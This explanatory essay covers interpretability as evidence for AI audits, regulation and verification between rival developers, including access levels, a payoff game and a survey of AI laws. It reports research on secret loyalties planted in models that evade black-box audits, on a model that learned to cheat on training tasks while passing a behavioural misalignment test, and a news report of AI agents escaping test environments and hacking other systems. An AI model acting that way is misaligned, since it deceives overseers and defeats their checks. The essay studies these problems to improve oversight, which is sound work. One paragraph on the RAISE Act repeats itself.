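# Interpretability as a tool for audits, regulation and international verification of AI

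## What does it mean to check a claim about an AI model by looking inside it?

Interpretability is the study of how an AI model's internal computation produces its behaviour. Most people judge a model by giving it a task and looking at its output. Interpretability researchers examine the numbers inside the model and try to work out which of them are responsible for what it does. The field is young, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) surveys what it has not yet solved.

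Developers make claims about their models that other people have reason to check. A company may say that its model cannot help anyone build a weapon, or that it gives honest advice about the company's own products. Customers, regulators and foreign governments can trust the claim, test the model's behaviour, or ask to inspect its internals. One argument for funding interpretability is that it could make such inspections useful, so that parties with little trust in each other could still agree on the facts about a model.

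### Weights and activations

Current AI models are very large pieces of arithmetic, and a toy spam filter can show their parts on a small scale. The filter scores each email by counting the exclamation marks and multiplying by 2. It then subtracts 5 if the sender is in the address book, and 4 if the email comes from a firm called Acme. Any email that scores above 3 goes to the spam folder. A stranger's email with three exclamation marks scores 6 and goes to spam, while the same email from Acme scores 2 and gets through. The numbers 2, −5 and −4 are the filter's weights, which are set during training and stay fixed afterwards. The score is an activation, a number that the filter computes anew for each email.

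Suppose the filter's maker says that it treats all firms alike. A sceptic who can only send emails and see where they land would have to think of trying Acme. Even then, for senders outside the address book, the favour changes the outcome only when the email has two or three exclamation marks. A sceptic who can read the weights sees the −4 at once. If that weight were 0, the same reader could conclude that the filter never favours Acme, which no number of test emails could show.

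Language models can't be read this directly. They have billions of weights, arranged in layers so that the activations of one layer feed the next, and no weight has a label such as "Acme". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) summarises the standard account, in which a model represents more concepts than it has activations, so a single activation can help represent several unrelated concepts. Researchers call this superposition, and much of interpretability is an attempt to undo it.

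### Four kinds of access

How much an outsider can examine depends on what the developer shares. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from software testing and adds "outside-the-box" for everything around the model.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
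| Black-box | The model's outputs for any inputs the auditor writes | Run test sets; search for inputs that make the model fail |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word, or some activations | Use that information to guide the search for failures |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients (which show how a small change in any number would alter the output), plus the freedom to train the model further | Apply the full range of interpretability methods; run much stronger searches for failures; bring out dormant abilities by further training |
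| Outside-the-box | Documents, source code, training data, deployment details, results of internal tests | Trace a fault to a dataset or a decision; design better-aimed tests |

Outside-the-box access, such as access to training data, is independent of white-box access to the weights. An auditor can have either without the other. Casper and colleagues also describe an arrangement just short of white-box access, which they call "de facto white-box", in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model through an interface but cannot copy the weights. This arrangement is meant to address developers' fear of theft.

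Apollo Research (2024), which evaluates AI models and contributed to the paper, published a summary of the same title that gives the basic reason for examining more than a model's outputs. An evaluator who understands why a model behaves well has more reason to trust it than one who has only seen it do so.

Other papers define these levels of access differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which covers investigations after an incident, includes training data in white-box access. It defines grey-box access as access to what a company holds when it deploys somebody else's model: the logs, the records of the model's actions, and the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede each conversation). Casper and colleagues would classify most of that as outside-the-box access. Readers therefore can't tell what access a "grey-box audit" involved unless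 they know which definition the auditor used.

### Methods for reading the inside of a model

A linear probe is the simplest tool. The researcher collects a model's activations on many texts, some involving a certain concept and some not, and trains a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier also succeeds on new texts, the activations carry information about the concept. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio described the technique in 2017. A successful probe does not show whether the model uses the information.

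Activation patching tests whether a model uses particular internal activations to produce its output. The researcher runs the model on one input, swaps in some of the activations from a run on another input, and checks whether the output changes as the proposed explanation predicts. In a variant called ablation, the researcher removes the activations instead. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes such interventions as tests of whether an internal variable is necessary, sufficient or causally relevant for a behaviour "on a specified distribution", meaning on a stated range of inputs, so the results don't cover inputs outside that range.

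Both methods need a starting hypothesis, which a sparse autoencoder can suggest. This is a second network trained to represent each long list of activations as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. People then try to name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. For example, one feature found in a version of Anthropic's model Claude responded to chocolate in recipes. Such a name is a guess until an intervention supports it. Circuit tracing, which Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues described in 2025, produces a graph of how features influence one another between the input and a particular output.

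The newest tools describe activations in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained language models to take activations as input and answer plain-language questions about them (*Activation Oracles*, 2025), but Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues report that the answers can be vague or made up (*Building Better Activation Oracles*, 2026). In a natural language autoencoder, which needs no questions, one copy of the model writes a description of an activation and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

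In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of the model's activations at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, before the model had written any of the next line. The researchers then edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" and "carrots" with "cheese". They converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped rhyming on "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house". The edit worked about half the time. The same description also mentioned a white jacket, which appeared nowhere in the text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account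 of the work, warns that false statements about the model's reasoning would be harder to catch than this one.

### Ability, tendency and absence

What counts as evidence depends on the kind of claim. One success proves that a model has a capability, but repeated failures don't prove that it lacks one, since a better prompt or a little further training may bring the ability out. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which models trained to suppress certain abilities regained them after further training on a small number of examples.

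Other claims are about a model's disposition, meaning what it tends to do across situations. A single example proves very little about disposition, because almost any model will do almost anything once. The evidence is how often the model behaves that way, and this rate is informative only with a comparison and a description of the situations sampled. If a model flatters users in one conversation out of fifty, that rate alone doesn't show whether it is better or worse than its rivals, or whether it would behave the same way with users unlike those in the test.

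An absence claim is a claim that a model lacks some property, for example that it has no hidden objective or cannot do X under any circumstances. Such a claim covers every situation, including those nobody has thought to try. Black-box testing can reveal a failure by finding an input that produces it, but Casper and colleagues point out that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. A thorough understanding of the model's computation could provide evidence that a failure does not exist, as the zero weight would have done in the spam filter. However, Casper and colleagues call scaling this kind of analysis to large models an open challenge.

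### Who does the checking

An auditor is an outside organisation that examines a model, or the company behind it, against stated claims or standards. It can do this before a model's release only if the developer invites it or the law requires the audit (Diakopoulos, 2026, *Auditing AI Behavior*). Usually the developer invites it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and which give developers substantial influence over the audit's timing and scope and the publication of its results. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that developers often give outside evaluators only black-box access, and only for days. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had less than a week with Claude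 Sonnet 4.5. A developer cooperates because it wants something from the audit, such as its customers' confidence, and an auditor who finds a problem can only report it and hope that somebody else acts.

Depending on the statute, a regulator may be able to demand access to a model and punish a refusal, but it still starts from a weak position. *AI Forensics* treats a regulator who arrives after an incident as the typical black-box investigator, because deeper access requires the cooperation of whoever holds the model. A developer forced to comply has reason to hand over only what the order names.

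A treaty partner is a state, or an inspectorate acting for several states, that checks whether another state is keeping an agreement about AI. It has only the rights that the inspected state has consented to, and that state can withdraw its consent. Nuclear inspection is the obvious precedent. Casper and colleagues count more than 300 International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors, from about 80 countries, who visit nuclear sites. In an AI inspection, the inspectors may suspect the state of hiding a forbidden model, and the state may suspect the inspectors of using the visit to steal a permitted one.

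### An example: the claim of no hidden favouritism

Suppose a developer states that its model has no hidden instruction to favour a particular company or government. The developer is denying that the model has a secret loyalty. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* says a model has one when somebody has intentionally caused it to advance a specific actor's interests without disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. The actor, or "principal", could be a state, a corporation or an executive at the AI company itself. Favouritism written openly into a published document is a different problem, which *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* leaves to governance, market pressure and public scrutiny.

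Favouritism can enter a model by several routes, and the developer's claim does not cover them equally. Someone can train it into the weights or write it into the system prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged. It can also arise unintentionally. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said the behaviour was unintended. If that is right, a statement that Grok 4 had no hidden instruction to favour its owner would have been literally true but quite misleading to a customer. The parties have to settle whether the claim is about an instruction or a tendency before anyone gathers evidence.

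An auditor with black-box access asks the same questions many times about the suspected principal and about similar companies or governments, and looks for a difference in the answers. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, did this with 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies. They put the stories to 21 of those companies' own models, using 25 prompts, and had other models grade how favourable each response was. They measured partiality on a scale where 0 means a company's models treat their maker like the other companies, and 1 means complete favour towards the maker and complete disfavour towards the rest. xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04, all well beyond what chance would produce. The models of Alibaba, Meta and Google showed no such effect.

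A result like xAI's would be strong evidence against a claim that a model is even-handed. It would be much weaker evidence against a claim that the model has no hidden instruction, because outputs do not show what caused the favouritism. Finke and Casper list three possibilities that their data cannot separate: the company intended it, other development choices produced it by accident, or the model developed a goal of protecting its maker without anyone building that in. A clean result would be weaker evidence still, since a loyalty that is active only under rare conditions may never show up in the sample.

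Grey-box access lets an auditor make the same comparison more precisely. Suppose the model answers "yes" when the auditor asks whether Acme is a trustworthy supplier, and "yes" again for Acme's rival. If the auditor can also see that the probability of "yes" was 0.98 for Acme and 0.60 for the rival, they have found that the model leans toward Acme, though Acme's record may justify this.

White-box access lets the auditor investigate whether the model's computation gives the principal special treatment. Casper and colleagues consider the related case of a chatbot that may pander to its users' politics. If a classifier could not tell from the chatbot's activations whether a user had revealed that they were conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against pandering than any collection of balanced answers. Favouritism towards a company is harder to rule out this way. A model has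 to distinguish Acme from its rivals to answer questions about them, so a probe that detects "Acme" is not evidence of favouritism. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* narrows the target to whether the model gives an entity a special role in guiding its actions compared with control entities, and says this may be difficult to distinguish from ordinary knowledge of the entity.

The auditor could use activation patching to replace the activations for Acme's name with those for a rival's while the model writes a purchasing recommendation, then check whether the recommendation shifts more than it does for other pairs of comparable firms. A circuit trace that ran from Acme's name to the recommendation through a feature for "my developer's business partner" would be damaging to the developer. Finding no such route would help the developer only to the extent that the methods would have found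 one if it existed.

Looking inside a model would not reveal an instruction in its system prompt if the auditor examined the model without that prompt. In May 2025, Grok gave users responses about "white genocide" in South Africa. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported xAI's explanation that someone had bypassed the company's review process for prompt changes. Inspecting Grok's weights would not have revealed the change. A copy of the prompt and a record of its edits, which are outside-the-box evidence, would have shown what was changed and by whom. xAI responded by publishing its system prompts, according to VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*.

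Training data, internal messages and interviews with staff belong to the same category, and they are far more direct evidence of intent than anything in the weights. They can also reveal a loyalty that behavioural tests miss. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, planted a loyalty to a politician in small open models and found that black-box audits mostly missed it, while a check of the training data flagged it. But the auditor sees only the documents and data that the developer hands over. If the developer is willing to lie, the auditor also needs a way to establish that the files are complete and that they belong to the model the public is using.

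## Why would interpretability help when the danger comes from competition between many actors?

A customer who asks whether a model secretly favours Acme wants to know whether to rely on it. A rival developer may instead suspect that the model's maker is skipping safety work to release first, and that suspicion gives the rival a motive to skip some of its own. Evidence about the model could weaken that motive, even if neither company's model ever deceived anybody.

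Discussions of AI risk often divide harms into accidents, where a system malfunctions, and misuse, where someone uses a working system to do harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued in 2019 that this division obscures the harm a technology can do by changing people's environment and incentives. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) calls such harms structural risks and gives joblessness, military conflict and threats to political institutions as examples.

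A scenario is multipolar when several companies or states have powerful AI and none of them can decide the outcome alone. Andrew Critch's essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) describes an extreme case, the "production web", in which companies hand more and more of their management and production to AI and trade mostly with other automated companies. Together they use up resources that people need to survive. No company intends this, and each company's AI may be doing roughly what its owner asked.

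### The argument in steps

Askell and colleagues believe that many AI companies would prefer a safer pace, but testing takes time and being first may be worth a lot. Each company can gain by speeding up while the others hold back, so all of them may end up taking more risk than any of them wanted. This collective action problem can arise even without a final goal to reach first, since companies may race simply to stay ahead. Askell and colleagues concede that the advantage of being first could turn out to be weak, because latecomers can build on the leader's research. Companies would then have less reason to race, and a remedy would be less necessary.

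A company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, and the public may be no safer for it. So it will hold back only if it expects its rivals to do the same. Their promises give it little reason to expect that, because a company that meant to race would promise the same thing. Holding back is less risky if the company can check whether its rivals are keeping their promises.

Interpretability could let rivals make agreements that they would otherwise have to refuse because they couldn't check them. If two companies agreed not to train any model with more than a certain amount of computing power, inspectors could check that by looking at chips and electricity. But the companies might also agree not to release a model that can help design a pathogen, or one that secretly serves its maker's government. Inspectors would then have to show that a model lacks a certain ability or inclination,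 and a good enough reading of its internals might establish that where testing can't.

Interpretability helps only if all of these conditions hold. It adds nothing to an agreement that covers only chips, and it can't stop a race between parties who would keep racing even if they knew everything about each other's models.

### Where the argument came from

The argument comes more from people who study governance and cooperation than from interpretability researchers. Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) lists four benefits of interpretability research as seen by Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. Developers could examine a model before release and start again if it had learned the wrong thing. They could design models deliberately instead of by trial and error. They could reward a model for how it reached an answer as well as for the answer itself,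 and they could learn about the world by studying a trained model without letting it act. All four help developers with their own models rather than with checking other developers' models.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) considers checks between rivals. It defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and arguments. One question it aims to help answer is whether a developer can verify that its competitors will follow best practices and not cut corners. It warns that without such verification there could be a "race to the bottom" on safety, both in commercial fields such as self-driving cars and in military ones. Interpretability is one of the ten mechanisms it proposes, along with third-party auditing, audit trails and precise measurement of computing power. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe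 et al., 2020) lists commitment, the ability to make promises that others can believe, among the capacities that cooperation depends on.

Critch's *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020) makes the strongest case for interpretability in particular. It scores ten research fields on how much they help to prevent catastrophes on the scale of human extinction. Interpretability gets 8 out of 10, tied with accountability for the highest score. Preference learning, which teaches AI systems what people want and is central to much alignment research, gets 1. Critch calls the scores "entirely subjective", but his reasoning is clear. He doubts that matching one AI system to one person's wishes will be enough in a world where many institutions and many systems interact. Institutions that use a lot of AI "could become opaque to one another", which would make it harder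 for them to cooperate. He thinks preventing this may be the most important use of interpretability, and cites theoretical work in which some transparency between decision-making agents makes cooperation easier.

Critch also gives a political reason. Legislators seldom require what companies can plausibly call impossible, and companies can make that claim more easily when a method is ten years away than when it is one year away. Researchers who publish a working method remove that excuse. On this view, interpretability could help regulation before any regulator uses it, as long as researchers do not exaggerate what it can do.

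Interpretability researchers were slower to take up the idea. Neel Nanda's *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022) lists nineteen reasons to do interpretability research. One is that actors who can interpret each other's systems will find it easier to trust each other, and another is that regulators could write better rules if they had tools for auditing models. When a small discussion group rated all nineteen, regulation came second to last and trust between actors came last. Nanda warns readers not to take these quick ratings seriously, so they are better evidence of what researchers were thinking about than of how good the reasons are.

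Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, commented on Nanda's list that auditing a finished model lacks a "great story for wins". Shah reasoned that if the audit finds nothing wrong, the model would have been fine without it, and if it finds a fatal problem, the company holds the model back and somebody less careful releases a similar one. A year later Shah added that this understated the value of auditing, because rivals who know that a company audits its models deeply will worry less about what it might release, and so may be less inclined to race it. Shah called the effect important but had no strong opinion on how it would play out.

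### An illustration with two developers

A small game with invented payoffs illustrates how good an inspection would have to be. Developers A and B have each promised to hold back a risky kind of model. If both keep the promise, each gets 3. If one races in secret while the other holds back, the racer gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. B inspects A, and if it finds a breach it starts racing too, which leaves both with 1. B's retaliation is the only penalty in the game. Arms control works in much the same way, since no outside authority forces states to comply and they mostly rely on reciprocity, as Brundage and colleagues point out.

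Suppose that A expects B to keep its promise, and that the inspection detects a breach with probability *p*. If A races, it gets 1 with probability *p* and 4 otherwise, an average of 4 − 3*p*. If A holds back, it gets 3. Holding back is better when 3 > 4 − 3*p*, that is, when *p* > 1/3. So an inspection that missed more than half of all breaches could still be enough to make A keep its promise.

That result assumes that the inspection produces no false alarms. Let *q* be the probability of a false alarm, in which B wrongly concludes that A has cheated and starts racing. A's average payoff from holding back is then 3(1 − *q*) + *q*, or 3 − 2*q*. Holding back is now better only when *p* is greater than (1 + 2*q*)/3.

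| False-alarm probability *q* | Detection probability *p* must exceed | A's average payoff from holding back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 2.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.47 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.87 | 1.4 |

With a false-alarm probability *q* of 0.2, the inspection has to catch nearly half of all breaches, up from a third, and the agreement is worth less to A even if everybody keeps it. The required probability of catching a breach, *p*, is always higher than *q*, so a tool that flags honest and dishonest developers equally often can't sustain the agreement, however many breaches it catches.

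The table also makes the tool look better than it is, because it covers only B's inspection of A. Suppose that A inspects B with the same tool, that the two inspections err independently, and that either false alarm ends the agreement. With *q* at 0.2, two honest developers would pass both inspections only 64% of the time, and *p* would have to exceed about 0.57.

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation more likely, and these closely fit this game. One is trust between the developers. The other four concern the payoffs: a large shared gain from cooperating, a small loss for a developer that holds back while the others race, a small gain from cheating, and a large shared loss if everybody races. Inspection can build trust, but it does not change the payoffs, which determine how accurate inspection has to be. The more a developer thinks it could gain by cheating, the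 more accurate its rivals' inspection tool must be. If A believed that racing alone would bring a decisive lead worth 9 instead of 4, *p* would have to exceed 3/4 even with no false alarms.

Verification makes an agreement between developers easier to keep, but even a perfect inspection would not bring one about. A developer that expects its rival to race whatever happens gains nothing by holding back, so a race that has already started can continue.

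### Harms that are not inside any one model

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), the best-known attack on the whole case for interpretability, works through Nanda's list and rejects most of it. Segerie points out that many routes to catastrophe, such as the production web, involve no deceptive AI. Fully understanding a danger also does not remove it, since atomic bombs are still dangerous even though physicists know exactly how they work.

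Structural harm is hard to find by inspecting models. An inspector could examine every model in the production web, report correctly that each was doing what its owner wanted, and miss the disaster. The same could happen if institutions gradually lost control by optimising for poor proxies, such as reported crime instead of safety.

Supporters of the multipolar argument can reply that they never expected inspection to find the harm inside a model, only to support an agreement that would prevent it. That reply is convincing for a race between a few laboratories, because the parties are known and could promise each other something specific about their models. It is much weaker when a whole economy is being automated, because thousands of companies take part and it is unclear what each would have to promise.

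### Promises about chips and conduct

The promises that matter most may be about what developers do rather than about their models. Brundage and colleagues give six examples of claims a developer might make, including promises to follow stated rules on data use, to run AI systems on secure cloud services, and to report any harm the systems do to society. Only one of the six, a promise not to create or sell systems intended to cause harm, has much to do with a model's properties, and even that one depends on the developer's intent.

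A recent proposal has a similar emphasis. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies should slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He calls embedded evaluators the key step in making such commitments verifiable. These are outsiders with continuing, employee-like access to a company, who would check that it follows its safety practices and report incidents. Most of that is outside-the-box work, but Amodei also wants them to help assess the alignment of models and of the processes that train them, which may well require studying the models' internals.

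Segerie thinks that people who want coordination should work on it directly, through governance and by persuading experts and the public. Segerie writes that a short public statement on AI risk has already done more for coordination than interpretability probably ever will. Segerie responds "Evals, evals, evals" to the hope that companies will come to see inspecting a model's internals as part of due diligence, because behavioural evaluations already exist and can be required without waiting for a scientific breakthrough.

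Two replies to Segerie's essay address this. Hubinger argued that good safety evaluations will probably need interpretability, which would make the choice between them a false one. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, wrote that most work on coordination helps people act now but does little to help them find better ways of acting later. Neither reply shows that interpretability deserves more money than governance, but they suggest a sensible division of labour in which an agreement relies on chips, records and staff for most of its terms and on interpretability for the few that are about the model itself. The strength of the multipolar argument for interpretability depends on how important those few terms are.

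### Faster progress for everyone

Methods for understanding models can also help people build stronger ones. Segerie notes that understanding induction heads, the parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns, led to better model designs. He adds that engineers have made models run faster with a technique much like the logit lens, which reads a model's provisional answer from its middle layers. Segerie expects this to be the usual outcome, because researchers can measure capability much more easily than safety, and concludes that the world is "not coordinated enough" for interpretability research to be public.

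In the two-developer game, a discovery of this kind could raise the payoff from racing alone. If that payoff rose from 4 to 5, the required detection probability, assuming no false alarms, would rise from 1/3 to 1/2. Interpretability research could therefore improve inspections and still leave the agreement harder to keep. Secrecy would do little to solve this. A company might keep a method secret and use it to improve its own models, but it can't use the method to reassure a rival that isn't allowed to understand it.

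Olah accepts that the research probably speeds up capabilities. In Hubinger's account, he bets that the good outweighs the bad because the two tend to arrive together. If designing models through understanding works better than automated trial and error, progress will speed up, but developers will also understand what they are building. If it does not, interpretability will do little to speed up progress and will still be useful for audits. This bet is reasonable for someone concerned mainly with whether developers understand their own models, but less comforting for someone concerned mainly with the race. Neither Olah nor Segerie measures the effect, and two examples are not enough to show that it is large.

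### False reassurance

A weak interpretability tool may be worse than none if people trust it. Segerie warns that researchers too easily feel they understand a model, and cites work showing that most methods for highlighting the pixels behind an image classifier's decision are misleading. Supporters of interpretability share this worry. Brundage and colleagues warned in 2020 that misleading explanations could create "unjustified trust". In *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) want auditors, certifiers and insurers to rely on evidence from model internals. But they caution that "explanation theater", a compelling story that fails under scrutiny, could give all of these groups false confidence.

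In this game, the developer that overestimates the inspection bears the loss. Suppose B believes its inspection catches 90% of breaches, while A knows it catches 10%. A would get 3.7 on average by racing, so it breaks its promise. B keeps holding back and gets only 0.1 on average. Without the inspection, B would have refused the agreement, raced, and got 1. This kind of mismatch is a realistic danger because a developer that knows its own models well is also likely to know where an outsider's methods fail.

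In the discussion of Segerie's essay, Ngo objected that nobody can judge new science by asking what it is good for today, and compared this to asking Galileo for the practical uses of astronomy. Segerie answered that this argument would justify any research. Shah described interpretability as a bet on creating new abilities that other safety techniques could build on. Segerie has since written that some of the essay's claims are now incorrect and that progress looks more feasible, mainly because of sparse autoencoders, but still stands by its view of what the field should prioritise.

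Readers have since cited several results against the essay, including one from OpenAI. Researchers there studied a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on its training tasks. It scored 0% for misalignment on their main behavioural test, the same as the original model, but using a sparse autoencoder, they found that a feature linked to a "toxic persona" was more active than in the original. This counts against Segerie's claim that interpretability methods were nowhere near detecting this kind of problem. However, a rival couldn't use the result to estimate how often such a method would miss a breach or wrongly implicate an honest developer.

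Olah's team had already begun using an experiment that could supply those numbers. In the "auditing game" that Hubinger describes, one researcher secretly alters a model, for instance so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher then tries to work out what changed, using only interpretability tools and without looking at the model's mistakes. Repeating the game over many models gives an estimate of *p* for the kinds of alteration the first researcher thought to make. If some of the models are unaltered and the second researcher doesn't know which, the game also gives an estimate of *q*.

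## Why do current laws and agreements rely on behavioural evaluations?

The main AI laws require developers to test their models, record the results and report serious incidents. A regulator who applies these laws learns what a model did in tests and what its developer has written about it, but usually very little about what happens inside the model. The laws also don't require an estimate of how often an inspection would miss a breach or accuse an honest developer.

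| Instrument | What developers must do | Evidence it accepts | Mention of model internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Evaluate models that pose a "systemic risk", reduce the risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | Evaluations that follow standard protocols, including adversarial testing | None |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter (voluntary) | Carry out the same duties in more detail, usually with outside evaluators | State-of-the-art evaluations and documents | Activations and gradients, as examples of access for outside evaluators |
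| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Give the European Commission access when it evaluates a model | The findings of the Commission or its experts | Source code and "further appropriate technical means" |
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents within 15 days | The developer's own reports | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same, with 72 hours to report an incident | The developer's own reports | None |
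| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Assess and reduce the risks of the largest models; explain the results of "high-impact" systems | Documents for the ministry | Explanations, as far as technically feasible |
| China, Interim Measures on generative AI | Pass a security assessment and register the algorithm before offering certain public services | Samples of the model's answers, and documents | An account of how the algorithm works, if regulators demand it |
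| White House Accord on Super Intelligence (voluntary) | Set up four layers of controls and audits | Reports from internal teams and outside auditors | None |

### Europe's rules

The EU AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models (such as those behind chatbots) whose abilities or reach could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission can add other models based on criteria such as capability evaluations, the number of users and access to tools.

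Article 55 requires the developers of these models to perform "model evaluation" with state-of-the-art methods. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The wording allows evidence from a model's internals but does not require it.

Companies can sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply with the law. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), treats model evaluation as "a range of methods" and recognises that signatories will often have to use at least the state of the art. If a way of reading model internals became the state of the art, signatories might have to adopt it even if the law did not change.

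According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the Code already requires signatories to give independent evaluators "adequate access", with examples that include activations, gradients and the version of the model with the fewest safety restrictions. Much of this is what Casper and colleagues call white-box access. But these are only examples, so an evaluator who receives less can't easily show a breach. Signatories can also go without outside evaluators if the model has already proven comparably safe, or if reasonable efforts to find qualified ones fail.

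The Code's rules on testing are more cautious than its rules on access. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes a duty to minimise both "under-elicitation", where a test fails to bring out what a model can do, and deception by the model during the test. The suggested measures include better prompts, more computing time, extra tools and further training, all of which are meant to draw better evidence from the model's behaviour. Evidence from the model's internals might be more useful against deception, but the suggestions don't include it.

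Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to its *Article 92* page, it can evaluate a model to check compliance or investigate systemic risks, and can appoint independent experts to do so. Its implementing regulation, on EUR-Lex, restates its power to request access through the interfaces that software uses to query a model, or through other technical means, including source code. Draft procedural rules also covered model weights and the infrastructure that hosts them, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*.

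Article 92 may allow the Commission to look inside a model even if the developer objects, but it doesn't specify what to look for. The Commission's early use of these powers has concerned conduct. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they test and contain their models. In December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned formal investigations of both companies, which had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

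### American, Korean and Chinese rules

California's SB 53 places its heaviest duties on companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. They must also disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any.

SB 53 requires companies to report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. A company would normally discover this by observing the deceptive behaviour. The law doesn't require companies to show beforehand that a model has no inclination to deceive.

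New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes both as transparency laws and says Anthropic supported them partly because disclosure could provide evidence for stricter laws later. When the rules were first discussed, nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed requirements might have missed the important ones.

When the rules were first discussed, nobody knew what form the risks would take, and detailed requirements might have missed important risks. Disclosure could supply evidence for stricter laws later.

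South Korea's AI Basic Act, in effect since January 2026, comes closer to requiring an explanation of how a system works. Operators of "high-impact" systems, such as those used in medical care or hiring, must have a way to explain a result and the main criteria behind it, as far as is technically feasible. This limit fits Critch's observation that legislators rarely require what companies can plausibly call impossible. A better interpretability method would make the duty more demanding without any change to the law.

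China's 2023 Interim Measures let regulators ask a provider to explain its training data and algorithms, but the security assessment relies heavily on the model's outputs. Under a 2024 technical standard, providers should keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and sample the model's answers, at least 90% of which must be acceptable. This gives officials a clear pass mark, though a model that answers the questions well may behave differently in other situations.

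The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, contains no pass marks. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
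2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this and receives the auditors' reports.

The outside auditor assesses the company's controls, which may not involve examining the model. The companies could use interpretability to monitor alignment, but they are free to choose their methods. The agreement creates no legal duties. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the agreement's independent assessments and asks who audits the auditors. Desai's company sells accredited AI assurance, so it would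 benefit from stricter requirements for auditors.

### An inventory of 21 instruments

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that governments now want proof of things that behavioural tests can't prove. Their inventory covers 17 laws, codes and guidelines from 13 jurisdictions, plus four entries included for comparison. One of these four is SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

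For each instrument, they estimate the level of access that its evidence requires and the level that independent evaluators can usually get. They call the difference the "audit gap". Their scale runs from black-box access through outside-the-box, grey-box and white-box access to "state-embedded" access, where a government uses its own legal powers to inspect. A row is green if evaluators already have enough access, amber if a special access arrangement could close the gap, and red if evaluators don't yet have the access they need at any scale.

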